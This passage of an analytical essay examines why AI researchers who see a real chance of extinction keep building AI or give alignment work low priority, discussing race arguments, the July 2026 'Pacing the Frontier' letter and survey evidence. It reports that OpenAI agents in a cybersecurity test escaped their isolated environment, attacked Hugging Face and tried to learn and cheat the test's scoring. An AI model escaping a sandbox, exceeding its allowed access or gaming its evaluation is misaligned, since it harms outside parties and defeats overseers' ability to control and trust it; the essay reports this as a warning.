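Nanda's reason applies only to people whose work makes AI safer. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and a worried researcher in a job like that needs a different reason.

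### Whether someone less careful would take over

Many people at Anthropic have such an argument, by Coxon's account. He said that they understand the danger well, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first. (At OpenAI, he thought, many people had not really taken in what was at stake.)

A small example shows how the argument works. Suppose that the first superintelligence carries an 8% risk of an extinction-level outcome if a careful company builds it and a 12% risk if a careless one does. If the careful company competes, it has an even chance of getting there first, and the overall risk is

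$$0.5 \times 8\% + 0.5 \times 12\% = 10\%$$

If the careful company withdraws, a careless company is certain to be first and the risk is 12%. By staying in the race, the careful company lowers the risk by two percentage points, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths among people now alive. Its employees can believe without contradiction that the technology is terribly dangerous and that their company should keep building it.

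But another strong competitor also makes the others hurry. Suppose the extra haste leaves everyone less time for testing and adds two points to the risk, whoever wins. The overall risk with the careful company in the race is then

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 14\% = 12\%$$

and its participation achieves nothing. If the haste adds three points, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by competing. The argument therefore depends on how much safer the careful company really is, how likely it is to win, and how much it speeds up the race. Nobody has measured any of these, and employees of the careful company have an obvious motive to judge all three generously.

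Individual researchers make a similar argument when they say the company would just hire someone else. Suppose a pretraining researcher would bring superintelligence forward by ten days over her career, and her replacement would bring it forward by nine, so that her staying makes a difference of only one day. The same reasoning reduces the good she does by the same proportion. If her work also speeds up medicine, her replacement would have done nine tenths of that too. Little would therefore be lost if she moved to alignment research, where experienced people are scarce and she could do much more good.

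Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, and presented it as adding one more voice from inside the industry. It drew 110 million views, and hiring another pretraining researcher cannot undo its effect on public debate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing worry about AI safety into the mainstream.

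Coxon himself objects to the argument because of who gets to decide. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him calling entry into the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). He also thought anyone who accepts the race should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. The example above compares only competing and withdrawing. Both would look bad next to a third choice in which all the companies slowed down together and the risk fell to 5%.

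People who think extinction is more likely do not seem more likely to leave these companies. Alex Turner, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Robinson left despite worrying much less about extinction than Hubinger, who stayed. Staying is therefore poor evidence that someone does not believe their own estimate of the risk.

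### Whether a careful company improves the others

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restates the company's founding argument. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its practices to hire the same people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

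For this argument to hold, Anthropic's rivals have to copy its caution more than they react to its speed, and the practices they copy have to be good enough for the systems they are building. Anthropic does not have to build superintelligence first, but it has to stay careful even when caution would reduce its revenue or its lead. Amodei says it has often given up some of either for the sake of its mission, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

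Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, argued for leading in September 2026: "You can't do safety from second place." Amodei's view is milder, since he thinks a company that is behind still has some influence. If so, a company could give up some speed and keep some of its influence.

Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into both a race towards better practice and a race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate, so he sees this as a poor trade. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what candidates care about.

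A leading company can also use its influence to limit outside control. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run. Officials would have to prove an imminent risk to a single federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also end states' power to halt a model. Wiblin thinks pressure from employees has worked remarkably well because companies are afraid of losing talented people. Amodei describes a similar mechanism, but Wiblin wants staff to use it against their own employers, by resigning if necessary.

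### Whether a company could stop alone

A worried employee may agree that the race is a mistake and still think that her company cannot end it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. On this view, only an agreement that binds everyone can help, and it makes sense to keep working until there is one.

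Irving disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that companies overestimate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

Whether he is right depends partly on what the companies want. Suppose there are two, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and 5% if neither does. A company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe should slow down whatever its rival did, because that would cut the risk from 20% to 15% if the rival raced and from 15% to 5% if the rival slowed down too. A company faces a dilemma only if it values being ahead enough to accept the extra risk. It may want the money, or it may trust itself with superintelligence more than it trusts its rival. The second reason is a form of the argument that someone less careful would take the company's place, and it needs the same assumptions.

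The companies' best answer is that they have many rivals, so if one of them stopped, the risk would fall only slightly, say from 20% to 19.9%. This depends on how close the rivals are. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, either company could noticeably slow progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz thought in October that new models from Google and Meta might be narrowing the gap.

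Companies have made some sacrifices without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI temporarily paused training of a powerful model after its agents attacked another company in July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The pause shows that a company can slow down alone for a while, which weakens the claim that competition leaves it no choice. It doesn't prove Irving right, because a short pause gives up much less than leaving the race would.

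### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Most of the researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys do not work at these companies. In 2024, 34% of respondents preferred faster progress, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% chose the current pace, as Portfolio reports. The share who wanted slower progress was about the same as in 2023, but the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

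In the same survey, 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, while 63% wanted AI to develop at its current pace or faster. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents held both views, though sampling error could shift that figure.

The arguments about rivals cannot explain this group, because AI Impacts asked about the global pace, and if the whole world slows down, no careless competitor gets ahead. These respondents more likely expected great benefits from AI, or doubted that researchers would make good use of the extra time. Amodei had that doubt in 2023. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones, and he compares trying to do so to learning human psychology from bacteria.

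### The letter and the essay

By the summer of 2026 many people at the leading companies wanted at least the means to slow down. On 28 July more than a thousand of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

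The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about whether to do so could sign it. Mowshowitz collects their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any attempt to stop AI. Nanda signed because he wanted slowing down to be an option. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether it would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. They all took the danger seriously enough to want the option, so indifference to the risk cannot explain why they disagreed about when to use it.

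The signatories were still a small minority of all employees. According to a count made on the evening of 28 July and quoted by Mowshowitz, they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and probably include many people who do no research, so the share among researchers may be higher. Some people may also not have signed because they never saw the letter or thought it too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it opens by saying AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start a joint statement by praising the commute.

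Amodei signed the letter and then went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, says that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, starting now. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July showed how badly a group of agents could behave. During a cybersecurity test, the agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

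Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he said he did not want companies to stop training models. In November he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believed that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

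Coxon thought that a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". They disagree with Amodei mostly about whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe in the time available, and whether rivals would respect a halt.

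Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. The governments whose help it needs were less supportive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. By November the two countries had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

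## Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

The 2016 survey totals show that at least 13% of respondents must have given an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more while rating alignment work below other work in AI. The 2023 totals no longer show that any respondents held both views. In AI Impacts' page of full results, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 31% of respondents call alignment work more valuable than work on other AI problems, 39% call it equally valuable and 30% call it less valuable, down from 63% in 2016. Since 42% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, everyone who rated alignment work lower could have belonged to that group.

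### What the totals leave open

Imagine two fields, each with ten researchers. In both, six researchers give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, three rate alignment work above other AI work, and three rate it below, which roughly matches the 2023 shares.

| | More valuable | As valuable | Less valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First field: risk of 5% or more | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First field: risk below 5% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
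| Second field: risk of 5% or more | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second field: risk below 5% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total in each field | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A survey that published only totals could produce the same results for two different fields. In one, people who think catastrophe is more likely give work on preventing it higher priority, and nobody who sees a real danger rates that work below other work. In the other, only people who think catastrophe is very unlikely are enthusiastic about alignment work.

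The researchers in the second field are not necessarily irrational, but their ratings need much more explanation than those in the first. The actual 2023 respondents were probably somewhere between the two. Wherever they were, some of their ratings still need explaining. About 69% did not rate alignment work above other work, and 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so at least 27% did both. The corresponding minimum in 2016 was 41%.

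### What the individual answers could show

Anyone can check where the 2023 respondents fall, because AI Impacts has put their anonymised answers online, as it did for 2022. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compares the estimates of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question with the output of 241 language models, and directs readers to the survey data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, a wide enough spread that any strong link between probability and priority should be easy to see.

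Enough people answered both questions. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 2,704 gave probabilities for the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence and 1,321 rated the value of alignment work. At least

$$1{,}321 + 2{,}704 - 2{,}778 = 1{,}247$$

people must have done both. In a group of that size, if worried and unworried researchers differed by more than about five percentage points in how often they rated alignment work above other work, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

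Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Grace and colleagues break down the risk estimates by region, type of employer and how much thought respondents had given the subject, and AI Impacts adds seniority. Among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The lower share is consistent with long careers making people reluctant to see danger, but long experience of failed predictions about AI could have the same effect. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, who also have a lot invested in the field, the share was 56.3%, close to the figure for all respondents.

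A new analysis could also resolve a conflict in the 2024 preprint. In one table, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the same group's median answer is 5%. A median of 5% means that at least half of the group answered 5% or less, so one of the tables is wrong.

Comparing risk estimates with priority ratings would show how often researchers who see a real chance of extinction give alignment work low priority, but not why. If worried researchers rated the work no higher than unworried ones, their risk estimates might mean nothing, or they might think that nothing can be done. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people when they expected high-level machine intelligence, so at least 257 of them also rated alignment work, and probably several hundred more did. An analyst could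 use their answers to test whether timelines help explain the disagreement, by checking whether those who expected it sooner rated the work higher.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about who will give alignment work a high priority. The last row adds unfamiliarity as an explanation, since some respondents may not know what alignment work involves.

| Explanation | What should go with a higher priority | What would count against it |
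|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are not settled beliefs | Not the stated probability, which should shift with the response format | People give similar answers in percentages and in odds, and again a month later |
| The danger is too far off | Earlier expected dates | People who expect the danger in 10 years and in 50 years rate the work alike |
| The losses count for less, or the benefits outweigh them | A lower discount rate, more concern for people not yet born, smaller expected benefits | Ratings vary with none of these |
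| Effort would achieve little | A larger expected fall in risk from added effort | People who expect a large fall rate the work no higher |
| Researchers do not act on what they believe | Anonymity, or learning that colleagues are worried | Neither makes any difference |
| One can take the risk seriously and still build AI | Little difference between people inside and outside AI companies, who should disagree about what rivals would do | Both groups expect the same of rivals |
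| Researchers do not know what the work is | Knowledge of current alignment research | A description of that research leaves ratings unchanged |

Existing evidence covers only parts of this table. Changing the format greatly changed college graduates' estimates, but nobody has tried it on AI researchers. In the February 2026 survey, leaders who expected earlier dates tended to give the risk a higher priority, but earlier dates did not go with higher priority from one AI Impacts survey to the next. These results may not conflict, because expected dates could affect individuals' priorities even if other changes between surveys hid the effect in the group totals.

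Simple correlations could also mislead, because the value of added effort depends on factors multiplied together. A researcher who thinks nothing can reduce the risk should give the work a low rating whether she expects the danger in 2030 or 2080. If many respondents think this, expected dates will seem to matter little across the whole sample, even if they matter a lot to everyone else. An analyst would need to examine the effect of dates separately among people who think added effort would help.

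### Whether researchers know what the work is

The best evidence on unfamiliarity comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

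Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements he had drawn from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. The 42% figure is the most direct evidence that many experts see distance as a reason to set the danger aside. Because 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such AI was too far away to worry about.

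The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tended to want general AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think researchers should be concerned. These are tendencies across the sample, so an individual could hold beliefs from both clusters.

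Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) and 63% for *instrumental convergence* (the tendency of capable systems to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goal). Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since 43% knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. But a researcher who knows nothing about scalable oversight is poorly placed to judge whether anyone has a reasonable approach to the alignment problem. She might put the danger at 5% and still give alignment work a low rating because she can't picture what it involves.

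People who knew the safety terms were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

I think there is only weak evidence that learning about AI safety makes researchers more worried about the risks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation may come from safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks. Roughly 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight. If ten of them were safety researchers, and none of those ten thought we could always turn a system off, then about 25% of the other 16 thought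 so, which is much closer to the comparison figure of 41%. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and worried people may have been more willing to take the survey.

Field tried to change people's minds by randomly assigning each respondent to read the Russell piece that AI Impacts also uses, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts had a clear effect, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The three warnings also argued that advanced technology is dangerous, while a better test of unfamiliarity would describe what alignment researchers do. Field reports neither numerical probabilities of extinction nor comparisons of alignment work with other AI work, so his results can't show whether the people who see a real chance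 of extinction but don't make it a priority are the ones unfamiliar with alignment research.

### An audience before and after a talk

If people set their priorities by how likely they think extinction is, an argument that changes their estimates should also change their priorities. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured both in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

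The first question was the general one from AI Impacts, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the respondents, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The share agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, rose from 93% to 96%, and the share strongly agreeing rose from 73% to 85%. None of the questions was about policy.

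So answers about priority moved in the same direction as probability estimates. But these are group totals again, and Kestin and Soares do not report whether the same people changed both answers. The rise in strong agreement amounts to about 11 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been among the 29 who raised their estimates.

Before the talk, 43% of the audience had put the risk below 40%. Since 93% already called it a global priority, at least 36% held both views. People with very different estimates could therefore agree about priority, perhaps because agreeing required no sacrifice. The statement concerns what the world should do, so they could agree without ranking the danger against anything they would have to give up, which is the comparison that divides AI researchers.

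The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Agreement was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. The study had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

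Its results on familiarity are more useful. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the view that people who have barely considered the danger do not have settled probabilities. But familiarity had no clear relation to concern before the event, unlike in Field's survey. This may be because people who know little about AI risk and don't worry about it seldom go to hear Soares.

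*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities' follow-up to another survey, reports that 36% of members of the public who rejected the same statement said other priorities were more important. This was the most common reason, and many mentioned climate change. A question about global priority doesn't capture these competing priorities, so to understand them, a survey has to ask what people would put first instead.

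### A survey that would separate the explanations

In a decisive survey, the same AI researchers would answer questions about every term in the formula for the value of added effort. They would estimate the chance of an extinction-level outcome by 2035, 2050 and 2100, and how much a thousand more alignment researchers would reduce it. They would choose between preventing deaths now and preventing more deaths in 25 years, and say whether it matters if people who might have been born never are. They would also name the best alternative use of their own time, estimate how much good it would do, and compare that with the good they could do through alignment work.

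An analyst could then compare each person's rating with the one her other answers imply. Suppose a respondent thinks a thousand recruits would cut the risk from 5% to 4.9%, expects the danger in 25 years and discounts at 3%. Counting the 8 billion people now alive, each recruit would prevent the equivalent of

$$\frac{0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1.03^{25}} \approx 3{,}800$$

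deaths today. If she thinks her present work will save 100 lives, her own figures favour alignment work by a wide margin. If she still gives it a lower rating, then distance, discounting and pessimism about progress cannot be the reason, because she has already allowed for them. Either she does not believe her figures, or she does not follow them.

The survey would vary four things at random to help separate those two possibilities. Half of the respondents would give probabilities as percentages and half as odds. If using odds lowered the estimates a hundredfold but the ratings stayed the same, the ratings probably never depended on the estimates.

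The second variation would be anonymity. AI Impacts (2022) promised to keep individual answers anonymous in anything it published, so its surveys cannot show what researchers would say in front of colleagues. Researchers running a new survey could tell half of the respondents that their names will appear beside their answers, but would have to count how many then drop out. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling "a bit odd" about answering 65% in a similar survey when respected peers would probably say 10%. The commenter gave the higher figure anyway, believing the survey was anonymous.

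In the third variation, everyone would guess their colleagues' median estimate, and half would then learn the true figure. If pluralistic ignorance about the danger lowers researchers' ratings of alignment work, learning the true figure should raise them. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about timing in 2023, and only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist.

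Last, half the respondents would read a page about current alignment research, including open problems suited to their own specialty. With as many respondents as AI Impacts had in 2024, each of the four comparisons would be between two groups of about 790 people. That would probably be enough to detect a difference of six or seven percentage points in the share who rate alignment work above other work.

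Respondents might adjust their final rating to fit the figures they have just given, so half of them should rate the work first. They might also choose figures to justify a decision they have already made. For example, a researcher who does not want to change fields could say she discounts the future heavily. Asking the same questions about climate change or pandemics could reveal some of this. Someone who discounts deaths from climate change at 3% a year and deaths from AI at 20% probably has another reason for her priorities.

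The survey should also ask which remedies people favour, since people who agree about a danger may disagree about what to do. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mostly agreed about the danger of automated AI research but disagreed about whether regulators should set limits that developers must not cross. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

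Even this survey would record only opinions, and one of the explanations is about what researchers do. In 2023 AI Impacts let respondents keep their $50 payment or donate it to one of 15 charities. In a future round, the organisers could add a fund for alignment research and a fund for other AI research to the list, then compare each respondent's choice with their answers. Because donating $50 is a much smaller commitment than devoting a career to a problem, the organisers should also ask respondents a year later what they are working on.
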